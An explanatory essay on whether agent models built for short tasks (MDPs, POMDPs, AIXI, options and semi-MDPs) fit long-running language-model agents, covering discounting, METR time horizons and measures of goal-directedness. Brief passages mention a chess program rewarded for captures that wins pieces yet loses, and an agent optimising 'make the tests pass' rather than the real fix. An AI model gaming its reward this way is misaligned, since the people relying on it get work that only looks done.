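# Whether agent models built for short-horizon tasks still describe long-horizon AI agents

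## What are the standard agent models, and what makes a task long?

In AI, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and then observes the result. An agent model is a mathematical description of such a system that researchers use to explain or predict its behaviour. (This is different from the other common use of "model" in AI, to mean a trained neural network.) The same agent model may fit a chess program, a robot arm or a person. The best-known agent models come from operations research in the 1950s and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial, error and reward. Their textbook examples are small tasks, such as collecting cans with a robot, balancing a pole on a cart or playing a hole of golf.

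More recently, companies have built agents around language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce more text. Some of these agents work on one assignment for hours or days, and researchers mostly describe them with the older mathematics. Whether that mathematics still fits depends on its assumptions and on what counts as a long task.

### The observe-act loop

For example, an agent might be asked to fix a calendar program that shows some meetings an hour late. The agent receives the bug report, searches the code for anything related to time zones, and gets back a list of files. It opens one, reads it, and runs the program's tests, three of which fail. It changes a line and runs the tests again. Those three now pass, but another fails because a different part of the program had been compensating for the error. The agent then investigates that part. Eventually every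 test passes and the agent stops, and a final check scores the work as 1 if the bug is fixed or 0 if it isn't. Each round of observation, action and next observation is a step, and the whole cycle is the observe-act loop.

The language model cannot do this alone because it can only produce text. The software around it, the harness, reads the model's output, runs any command it contains, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The harness also stores files and decides what the model reads at each step. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, also includes retry logic and the management of any sub-agents in the harness. It reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

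A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. The bug-fixer's record grows with every file it opens and every test log it reads, and on a long job the record outgrows the window. One remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the record with a shorter summary and the loop continues. The summary can omit details. For example, "time-zone conversion fixed" leaves out the two earlier fixes that failed.

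### States, beliefs and histories

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the loop mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and numerical rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a can-collecting robot with two states, battery high and battery low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery risks draining it completely, which gives a reward of −3. A policy maps what the agent has observed to what it does next. Here it maps each battery level to an action, or to a probability for each action.

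"Markov" refers to the strong assumption that, given the present state and action, nothing earlier affects what comes next. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The robot's battery level meets this requirement by construction. For the bug-fixer, the complete contents of the computer would probably meet it, since they determine what each command will produce. But the agent sees only some of the files and some test results, and it doesn't know where the fault is.

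A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers this case. The state still obeys the Markov assumption, but the agent receives only observations that depend on it. The policy must therefore use the history of observations and actions, or a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state and which the agent updates as evidence comes in. Suppose the agent thinks a fault is equally likely to be in the time-zone function or the database. It runs a test that fails with probability 0.9 if the fault is in the time-zone function and 0.1 if it is in the database. If the test fails, the probability that the fault is in the time-zone function rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A POMDP can account for why the test was worth a step even though it repaired nothing. The belief also contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future, so it can serve as the state of a new MDP. However, even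 two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs, and exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute.

Most current work on language-model agents starts from this model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts the older practice of training a model on single replies, which amounts to a one-step MDP, with training an agent to act over many steps in a POMDP. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the agent chooses each action based on the whole interaction so far. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent is given a goal in ordinary language, acts through tool calls and code, and receives one reward at the end for success, which is almost exactly the setup in the calendar bug example.

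The computer scientist Marcus Hutter goes further and does without a predefined set of states. His AIXI is a model of an ideally intelligent agent in an unknown environment, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line. Without most of its subscripts, the line reads:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over computer programs q that could be generating the agent's environment and are consistent with everything the agent has perceived so far. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle k to the last cycle m of the agent's life. For each cycle from k to m, the alternating sums and maxima average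 over what the environment might return and pick the best action. The agent learns by discarding programs that are inconsistent with its growing history.

Nobody can run AIXI, because although a computer can approach its choice of action by calculating for longer, there is no general way to tell when it has reached the right one. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this the model's major drawback and offers a version with limits on program length and computing time, but that version was still far too slow to use. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) describes a rougher approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules, and it defines a policy as a function from a history to an action. Hutter presents AIXI as a "gold standard" for practical agents to aim at. For long tasks, AIXI's most important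 feature is probably its perfect memory of its entire history, which an agent with a context window and compaction lacks.

### How discounting sets a horizon

An agent in these models tries to maximise its return, the total reward still to come. If the task ends, the return can be a plain sum. If it goes on for ever the sum may be infinite, and the usual cure is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to its distance:

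G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a reward of 1 at every step, this infinite sum equals 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 100, the same total as 100 steps without discounting. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with learned models, calls this quantity by its common name, the effective planning horizon. Horizon here means how many steps ahead the important consequences lie.

A reward 1,000 steps away, beyond the horizon, keeps only 0.99 to the power of 1,000 of its value, or about 0.00004. If the bug-fixer needed 1,000 steps to earn its final reward of 1, a reward of 0.001 for something trivial at the start would be worth more than 20 times as much as the finished repair.

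*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) gives discounting a more physical interpretation, in which a process has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, as with a robot that may break down. At γ = 0.99, the process has a 1% chance of ending at each step and lasts 100 steps on average.

The figure of 100 is a convention rather than a cutoff, since the first 100 steps carry only about 63% of the total weight. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses a half-life instead, which is about 69 steps at a discount factor of 0.99. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), counts the steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight, which is 459 steps for all but 1%. So the claim that an agent "has a horizon of 100 steps" is ambiguous unless the definition is given. The horizon also need not stay constant.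 If the weights fall as a power of elapsed time, the half-life grows in proportion to the agent's age. That case is harder to handle. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), a paper in the AIXI line, extends its results only to discounts that fall faster than a geometric sequence, which keep the horizon below a fixed limit.

The standard models can describe long tasks, even with discounting. At γ = 0.9999 the effective horizon is 10,000 steps, and a task that is sure to end needs no discounting at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists tasks of fixed length, tasks that stop at a terminal state, and tasks scored by long-run average reward alongside the discounted kind. A long horizon tends to make learning and planning harder. *POMRL* examines agents that plan with an estimated model of their environment. When data are scarce, such an agent can do better by planning with a shorter horizon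 than the one used to evaluate it, and the best planning horizon lengthens as data accumulate. A low discount factor in a working system may therefore reflect how little the system has learned rather than how far ahead its designers care about outcomes.

### Four meanings of "long"

Counting steps is only one way to measure a task. Chen and colleagues use it, defining a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions that lead to completion.

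The number of steps in a task doesn't determine how much clock time it takes, because a step has no set duration. Sutton and Barto allow steps to be arbitrary successive stages of decision-making, so opening a file and waiting forty minutes for a full test run can each count as one. This is harmless as long as the environment stays the same until the agent acts. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that MDPs suit turn-based problems such as board games and fit badly where the environment keeps changing while the agent chooses. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about physical systems, which do not pause for a decision. The bug-fixer avoids this problem if it works alone on a copy of the code, but not if colleagues edit the same files.

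METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, measures a task's length in hours of skilled human work. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures difficulty, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an eight-hour task may take an agent an hour or two.

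In the remaining sense, a task is long if it produces or requires more text than a context window holds. Chen and colleagues complain, with some justification, that researchers conflate this with the number of steps. A task with thousands of steps can stay within a small window if the harness summarises aggressively enough, and one enormous log file can overflow a large window at the second step. They also distinguish both from long-term memory, which depends on whether the system preserves information between steps or sessions, so a model with a huge window still lacks it if every session starts blank.

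METR adds a condition that none of these counts captures, which is that the parts of a long task must depend on one another. It counts solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of an agent, could finish them in an hour. The same goes for finding one detail in a ten-million-word text, which would overflow most context windows but splits easily into pieces. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only in the light of earlier attempts. In MDP terms, the thousand problems are a thousand separate short processes, since no action in one changes the states or rewards of another. In the calendar bug, by contrast, the repair at one step created the failure at the next. This kind of dependence makes a task long in the sense that strains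 an agent.

It is less clear how far the distinction holds for very long work. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR staff member, raises the possibility that the concept of a time horizon starts to break down at several weeks of full-time work. It contrasts such work with a typical hour of debugging, which is nearly impossible to subdivide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

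### Three jobs for an agent model

An agent model can be good for one purpose and useless for another. The least demanding purpose is to represent what a system does in terms of observations, actions and rewards. It is harder to predict what the system will do in circumstances nobody has tried, and to explain why. People may also need the model to guide training or oversight, by helping them decide what to reward or which steps a human should check. This guidance can go wrong, as in Sutton and Barto's chess example, where a program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. Sutton and Barto also concede that the MDP framework "may not be sufficient to represent all decision-learning problems usefully". The word "usefully" matters most here, because it is easy to write down a representation that neither predicts nor guides anything.

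None of these jobs requires the agent to perform well. Sutton and Barto describe an agent that performs badly because it moves at random over a grid of 25 cells. It loses a point whenever it hits the edge and gets a bonus on two special cells, which then move it elsewhere. The model still gives the agent's expected discounted return from every cell. It also shows why the best cell gives an immediate reward of 10 but is worth only 8.8, since that cell sends the agent to a place where it will probably hit the edge.

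Conversely, an agent can succeed at a task even when the model of its behavior is wrong. Suppose someone models the bug-fixer with a policy that depends only on the latest test result. The model predicts that the agent will repeat a failed fix whenever the same error message returns. But the real agent keeps a file of notes, reads it, tries something else and finishes the job.

A low success rate on long tasks, taken alone, is evidence about agents, not about agent models. Testing an agent model requires comparing its predictions with what the agent did, including its failures. If the model correctly predicts that an agent will lose track of its task after context compaction, that failure is evidence for the model.

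### Task, organisational and strategic timescales

The standard models fit best on the task timescale, where the agent has one assignment, and the goal, available tools and scoring method stay fixed until the assignment ends. METR's tests, for example, are self-contained problems with clear success criteria, which an agent works on over many steps up to a limit on text and time.

On the organisational timescale, usually weeks or months of clock time, individual assignments start and end while a larger purpose persists. Several agents or people divide the work, pass it on and replace one another. METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have measures of success that no algorithm can score. Its own tasks largely leave out both features.

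The strategic timescale covers choices about what to aim for, such as which product to build or which line of research to drop. The consequences may take years to appear, and part of the work is finding out what the options are. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as a case where reinforcement learning is hard to apply, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Elapsed time is only a rough guide to these timescales. Deciding to abandon the calendar program is strategic even if it takes five minutes, while a three-week bug hunt stays on the task timescale as long as the goal and the tests don't change.

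## Can every long-running system be described as an observe-act agent?

Any system that receives inputs and produces outputs can formally be described as an observe-act agent. Its policy is the rule that links each history of inputs and outputs to the next output, or to a probability for each possible next output. If the state is defined as the entire history, the Markov assumption holds automatically, because the state leaves out no earlier event. The description therefore fits the calendar bug-fixer, a thermostat, a rock and a software company over ten years.

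The observe-act description fits everything equally well. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares agents, which pursue goals, with "devices", which respond mechanically to their inputs. It gives both the same mathematical form, a function from histories to probabilities for the next output, so that form alone can't distinguish an agent from a device.

### What it costs to treat the history as the state

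Suppose a system has 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations. Each step then has 100 possible action-observation pairs, so 50 steps have 100^50 = 10^100 possible histories. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could store a table with an entry for each history. The bug-fixer has far more than 10 possible observations, because its observations are pages of text.

Storage is the lesser problem, because a short program can define a huge table. The bigger problem is that these states never repeat. A history gets longer at every step, so a run never returns to an earlier state, and two runs share a state only if they have been identical up to that point. Someone who wants to know what the bug-fixer will do after a failed test will probably find no earlier case with exactly this history. To predict anything, they must assume that some histories are alike, for example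 that only the current code and the list of failed fixes matter. That assumption is a real claim about the agent, and it can be wrong. (An agent with limited memory has to treat some histories as alike too.)

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Adding a reward to the description does not by itself exclude any system. If every action earns a reward of 0, every policy has the same return, so every policy is optimal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) trace this observation to early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour. They also give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°. An observer can say that its goal is to set the room to 20° and that it always achieves this goal.

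Even if constant rewards are banned, a reward can be built to fit any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that one can assign +1 to each action the policy would take and −1 to every other action, which makes that policy the only optimal one. If the state is the whole history, the same method works for any deterministic system. But writing this reward down requires already knowing the policy, so it adds nothing to a record of what the system does.

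### Descriptions shorter than the behaviour

A better standard is whether the description is shorter than the behaviour it describes. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this with a picture of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture's ten rows each alternate ten black dots with ten white ones, a much shorter message can describe it, even if the message must also list a few misprinted dots. As the misprints multiply, the list of exceptions grows until the message is no shorter than the dot-by-dot list. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

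He also explains why you can't cheat by naming the picture "F" and sending one letter. A code with a name for every possible 900-dot picture needs names 900 bits long, so the saving disappears. A reward made to fit a particular policy fails in the same way, since specifying it takes as much information as specifying the policy.

For agents, the description that matters is in terms of goals. Ten years earlier, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the system will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act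 on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behavior "reliably and voluminously".

Predictions from the intentional stance need not be exact. Dennett remarks that in chess the stance usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves, that leaves three, which is still informative when we don't know how the opponent works internally. However, he also applies the stance to lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". So we need a way to tell when describing a system in terms of goals is useful.

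Orseau and colleagues compare how well a system's behaviour fits two descriptions, one as a device and one as an agent. Their test system moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The device description is a table that gives a move for each combination of the last move and the kind of cell ahead, with some chance of error. There are 24 combinations and about 10^14 possible tables. The agent description assumes that the system wants one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it, also with some chance of error. Each description averages over its possible tables or goals, and the two start with equal probability. Bayes' rule then updates these probabilities according to how likely the observed moves are under each description.

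The numbers below are negative logarithms of those likelihoods. Lower is better, and one can read them as description lengths.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changing balloons on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 if goals may change, 92.1 if not |
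| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A list of 100 moves with four choices each has a length of 138.6 on the same scale. Both descriptions of the random walk are longer than that, so neither captures a pattern, as with Dennett's noisiest picture. The 66-step route is inefficient, but the agent description of it is still clearly the shorter one, so this is a small example of an agent model describing poor performance well.

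The most relevant row for long-running systems is the one where the goal changes. An agent description with a fixed goal scores worse than the device table, while one that allows occasional goal changes scores much better than the table. If an observer assumes one goal for a three-week project and the goal shifts in the second week, the observer may wrongly conclude that the system has no goals. But a description that allows a new goal at every step could fit almost any behavior, so Orseau and colleagues make a switch less probable as the run goes on.

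### Changing the conditions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this kind of test. First, if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already about as short as it can be, so no description can compress it. Second, the test considers only what the system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is "optimal" for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

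Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy once its actions had different effects on the world. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Heading right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and heading left 30%. If the experimenter then starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left.

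Further changes show what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. A mouse that cares only about cheese then stops adjusting to the ice, because it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese. By running such experiments on every variable, the procedure can identify which are decisions and which are goals.

We might test the bug-fixer by changing the computer so that edits take effect only after a separate build command, and leaving the system to discover this. A system trying to fix the bug will start running the command, whereas a script that replays old edits will carry on as before. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency in current AI systems on this adaptation test.

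The test gives awkward results in some cases. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained reinforcement-learning systems the same way. Training would produce a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not count as an agent. Their proof that the procedure finds the right decisions and goals also assumes that agents respond optimally to every change. An agent that notices a change but responds badly could fail the test even though it has a goal.

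### Scoring how well a goal predicts

These tests sort systems into agents and non-agents, or give a probability that a system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much a proposed goal helps to predict behaviour. They begin by choosing a goal, such as getting cheese. For each average level of success that is possible, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the policy assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the system, and compare it with blind guessing:

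score = average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)], added up over all decisions

Here p is the probability that the best-fitting policy gives to the action taken, and n is the number of actions available. Take a mouse that heads towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time and has an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing between two directions gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69. (So does a mouse that always avoids it, since avoidance is just as predictable.)

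A constant reward gives a score of zero, because every policy earns the same and the most random policy is pure guessing. A reward tailored to the system's behavior is harder to exclude. MacDermott and colleagues show that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal defined over its own actions, so they recommend defining goals over effects on the world instead. A language model's actions are the text it produces, so measuring goals over that text would reveal little.

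The maximum score rises with the number of decisions because each decision is another chance to see evidence of a goal. For 50 decisions with 10 possible actions each, the maximum is about 115. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system directed at an outcome next week must appear at least as directed at what happens tomorrow, if it can influence next week's outcome only through tomorrow's variables. An evaluator could then find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the outcome.

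The measure is still far from practical for such uses. Computing it requires running other policies in the same environment, and may be intractable in environments much larger than the 40-square grid used in the experiments. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object to the whole approach of measuring goal-directedness. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every behaviour is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. If a black hole pulls the mouse in no matter which way it moves, whether it counts as goal-directed depends on how the observer models its choices. They also ask how to tell a goal from a slightly more specific one, such as winning a tennis match from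 winning it by a certain margin. And when two mice react to each other, the standard calculation for a single agent no longer applies. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only the fit between a formal model and a system.

The no-cheese case seems weak, because it makes sense for everyone to score zero when there is nothing to be directed at. The point about specific goals is stronger. "Fix the bug" and "make the tests pass" predict the same behaviour as long as the tests are good. Their predictions differ only when conditions change, such as when a test passes that shouldn't. But Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion does little to undermine the study of agent models, where the question is how well the model fits the system.

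### A model of the environment without a model of the agent

The general description is empty partly because researchers have put more effort into modeling environments than agents. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that environments have a standard mathematical model, the MDP or a close relative such as the POMDP, but agents have none. A particular learning algorithm can't serve as that model, because it is only one of the many things that could go on inside an agent. In their view, the lack of a standard model makes it hard to study the boundary between agent and environment, or the effects of limited resources, in a general way.

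We can still use an MDP to predict an agent's behavior if we assume the agent acts optimally. For a system that works for weeks, the prediction depends mostly on that assumption, which is probably false. The MDP describes the calendar program and its tests in detail, but it doesn't specify how the agent searches, what it writes in its notes, or when it gives up on an idea.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also criticise treating learning as the search for a solution. For example, a program that learns Go or backgammon by playing many games can stop learning once it plays well. This view follows from the mathematics, since every MDP has at least one optimal policy that needs no memory or randomness. They suggest also studying learning as continual adaptation, but leave open how to evaluate an agent when there is no final solution to compare it with. The work of a team that maintains a calendar program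 for years is closer to continual adaptation, because the program's users and code, and the services it depends on, keep changing.

Finally, they challenge the reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed. It holds that one can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward.

### Which goals can a reward express?

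Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles that lead to different histories with given probabilities. Four of their conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in their theory of rational choice:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
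- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same flip between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy all four have a utility function, which gives each history a number so that preferred gambles have higher average utility. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes the same result for tasks with finitely many trajectories. The reward for each step is then the change in utility from adding that step to the history. But computing this reward may require perfect memory of the history, which brings back the problem of using the history as the state.

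For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose that A is better than B by some amount. If the same step t comes before both, the difference between them must shrink by a factor γ(t), which depends only on that step, or stay the same. With all five axioms, and only then, utility has the familiar form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

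where h is the rest of the history.

Most of these axioms are harder to satisfy in long projects. Completeness fails if a team has no settled view on how to trade privacy against convenience, which is different from thinking them equally good. A budget can also make a team's preferences violate independence. Suppose a team wants as many features as possible while spending at most $100,000 on average. Plan A delivers five features for $100,000, and plan B delivers eight for $150,000, so the team prefers A. Plan C delivers one feature for $50,000. A coin flip between A and C averages three features for $75,000, while a flip between B and C averages four and a half for exactly $100,000. The team prefers the flip between B and C, but independence requires it to prefer the flip between A and C because it prefers A to B.

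Continuity fails too. If plan A already uses the whole budget, adding any chance of the overspending plan B breaks the limit, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as a mediocre but affordable plan. Bowling and colleagues construct similar examples for tasks with constraints. Several rewards can express more goals than one reward can, but *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* notes that they still cannot express every goal.

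Temporal indifference fails when the value of a later choice depends on an earlier one. For example, either of two date formats may be fine for the calendar program as long as every file uses the same one. The format of the second file matters a great deal once the first file has been written, even though it wouldn't matter if the second file were considered alone. No discount factor can turn that indifference into a preference. This failure is usually the easiest to repair, because adding the chosen format to the state is enough and the entire history isn't needed.

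A goal that breaks these axioms is still compatible with the observe-act loop, because the team's agents observe, act and follow some policy. But a single reward, added up over steps, does not capture what they are trying to do.

### Does agency depend on the observer's choices?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* takes the problem of meaningful goals further. It starts from the premise that a system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it observes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that each of these four properties depends on a prior choice by the observer, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

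The bug-fixer's notes are part of the environment if the agent is the language model alone, but part of the agent's memory if the agent includes the harness. Whether the bug-fixer adapts depends on how the observer defines its policy. An observer who looks only at the latest test result will see the agent change its response to the same error message, and call that adaptation. If the policy covers whole histories, the observer will see one fixed rule. Defining the policy this way lets the observe-act description fit every system, but it also hides adaptation, which Kenton and colleagues treat as the mark of an agent.

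Abel, Barreto and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave a precise definition of a reference frame, and a formal proof that agency depends on one, to later work. They make a good case that observers have to choose a frame. Their claim that these choices are arbitrary is less convincing, because some choices lead to shorter descriptions and better predictions than others. They mention predictive power themselves as a possible way to select a frame.

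In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) draw on biology for an account that depends less on the observer. They agree that learning is adaptation, but argue that evolution adapts in two ways at once. It improves solutions to existing problems, and it produces novelty without any fixed objective, as when organisms escape competition by moving into new niches. Nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers, so completeness fails. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a limit faces the same kind of constraint as the team with a budget, so independence fails too.

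Hamidi and Deacon then ask where rewards come from. Engineers supply them for machines. For animals, the usual answer is bodily needs shaped by evolution, but evolution requires things that already survive and reproduce. They therefore trace rewards back to physical systems that maintain themselves against decay. Their model is a pair of chemical processes that would each stop on its own but together keep rebuilding the conditions both need. Such a system has a boundary and can succeed or fail regardless of what an observer decides.

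The point about limits on risk is solid because it relies on Bowling and colleagues' own analysis. The point about niches is weaker, since evolution isn't an agent with preferences, and the lack of a ranking between species doesn't show that any one animal's preferences are incomplete. Hamidi and Deacon say they are not contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms and have not shown how their chemical process would produce evolution-like learning in a brain. Their account may explain why the bug-fixer's goal is borrowed from its users, but it gives little help in predicting which file the bug-fixer will open next.

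### Whether a framework has to predict anything

Perhaps it is unfair to expect predictions from the general framework. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out that the reward hypothesis was meant "to organize our thinking" about goals. They compare it to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a very simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Computer scientists have relied on that thesis for decades, though it does not predict what any particular program will print. They also cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that research programmes rest on core commitments that scientists do not test directly. On this view, the observe-act loop is a language for writing agent models, and the predictions come from particular models written in it, each with its own states, observations and goals.

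This is a reasonable defence, but it means that the loop's generality is no evidence that a particular model fits a particular long-running agent. Suppose a modeller describes the bug-fixer with a POMDP whose state consists of the current code and the location of the fault. The agent then asks a colleague for help, which was very unlikely under the model. The modeller can make the model fit again by adding a variable for whether colleagues are available. The model has improved if that variable also predicts what the agent does later. But if every surprise needs another variable, the description grows as fast as the behaviour, and the modeller is again just recording the agent's history.

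## How do options model decisions that last many steps?

A long run can be described briefly by grouping its steps into larger pieces. Someone who watched the calendar bug-fixer run 400 commands over an afternoon would report that it reproduced the bug, found the faulty function, repaired it and reran the tests. An ordinary MDP can't represent these pieces as single actions, because every action lasts exactly one step, after which the agent chooses again.

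Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, looked for the smallest extension of the MDP that could model multi-step decisions. They proposed the option, a course of action that can last many steps and that the agent chooses as a unit.

### The parts of an option

An option consists of:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option;
- an internal policy π, which gives the probability of each action while the option is running;
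- a stopping condition β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

Sutton and colleagues give the example of opening a door. The option is available only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. For the bug-fixer, "find the fault" could be an option that can start whenever a test fails. Its policy would be to read logs and search the code, and it would end once the agent knows which line is wrong.

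The agent picks an option that is available in the current state and follows that option's internal policy. After each step, the option ends with the probability given by β, or else continues. When it ends, the agent picks another using a rule called the policy over options. A single action counts as an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can mix single actions with longer options.

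Some options need a time limit, such as "search for the fault, but give up after 20 commands". A stopping condition that depends only on the present state can't express this, because the state doesn't show how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, whose choices may depend on everything since the option began but on nothing before that. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of how agents can find useful options, mentions a simpler substitute. If the option has a constant 1-in-20 chance of ending at each step, it lasts 20 steps on average without tracking how long it has run.

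Semi-Markov options are a compromise between using the entire history as the state and using only the latest test result. The agent needs the detailed record only during the current option. For example, the bug-fixer can keep track of which files it has opened while it looks for the fault. When the option ends, the state has to hold whatever later work will need, and the rest of the record can be discarded.

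Options also explain why an agent may act differently in what looks like the same situation. Suppose the time-zone file is open and one test is failing. The bug-fixer runs another test if it is still looking for the fault, but edits a line if it is already repairing it. This behaviour will seem erratic to an observer who records only the contents of the computer, and regular to one who also records which option is running.

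The options model works only if the agent organises its work into options. Anyone can cut a finished run into pieces and call each piece an option, but those labels predict no more than a reward tailored to fit the run. The description is useful if a few options keep recurring and we can infer from the current one what the agent will probably do next.

### Why an MDP with options is a semi-MDP

In a semi-Markov decision process (semi-MDP), an action can take a variable amount of time. A semi-MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the expected reward for each action in each state, and the joint probability of where the action will end and how long it will take. Sutton and colleagues prove that any MDP becomes a semi-MDP if the agent chooses only from a fixed set of options and runs each one until it ends. This is because once an option starts in a given state, the MDP's transition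 probabilities and the option's own policy and stopping condition determine the probability of every outcome, and nothing that happened before the start affects it.

To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of its outcome. This has two parts:

r(s, o) = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ

p(s′ | s, o) = sum over k of γᵏ × (probability that o ends in s′ after k steps)

Here s is the state where option o starts, s′ is a state where it may end, and k is the number of steps it takes. The first part is the discounted reward collected while the option runs. The second is the probability of ending in each state, discounted by how long the option takes, so its values usually add up to less than 1.

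A Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For an agent that chooses the best available option every time, the equation is

V(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

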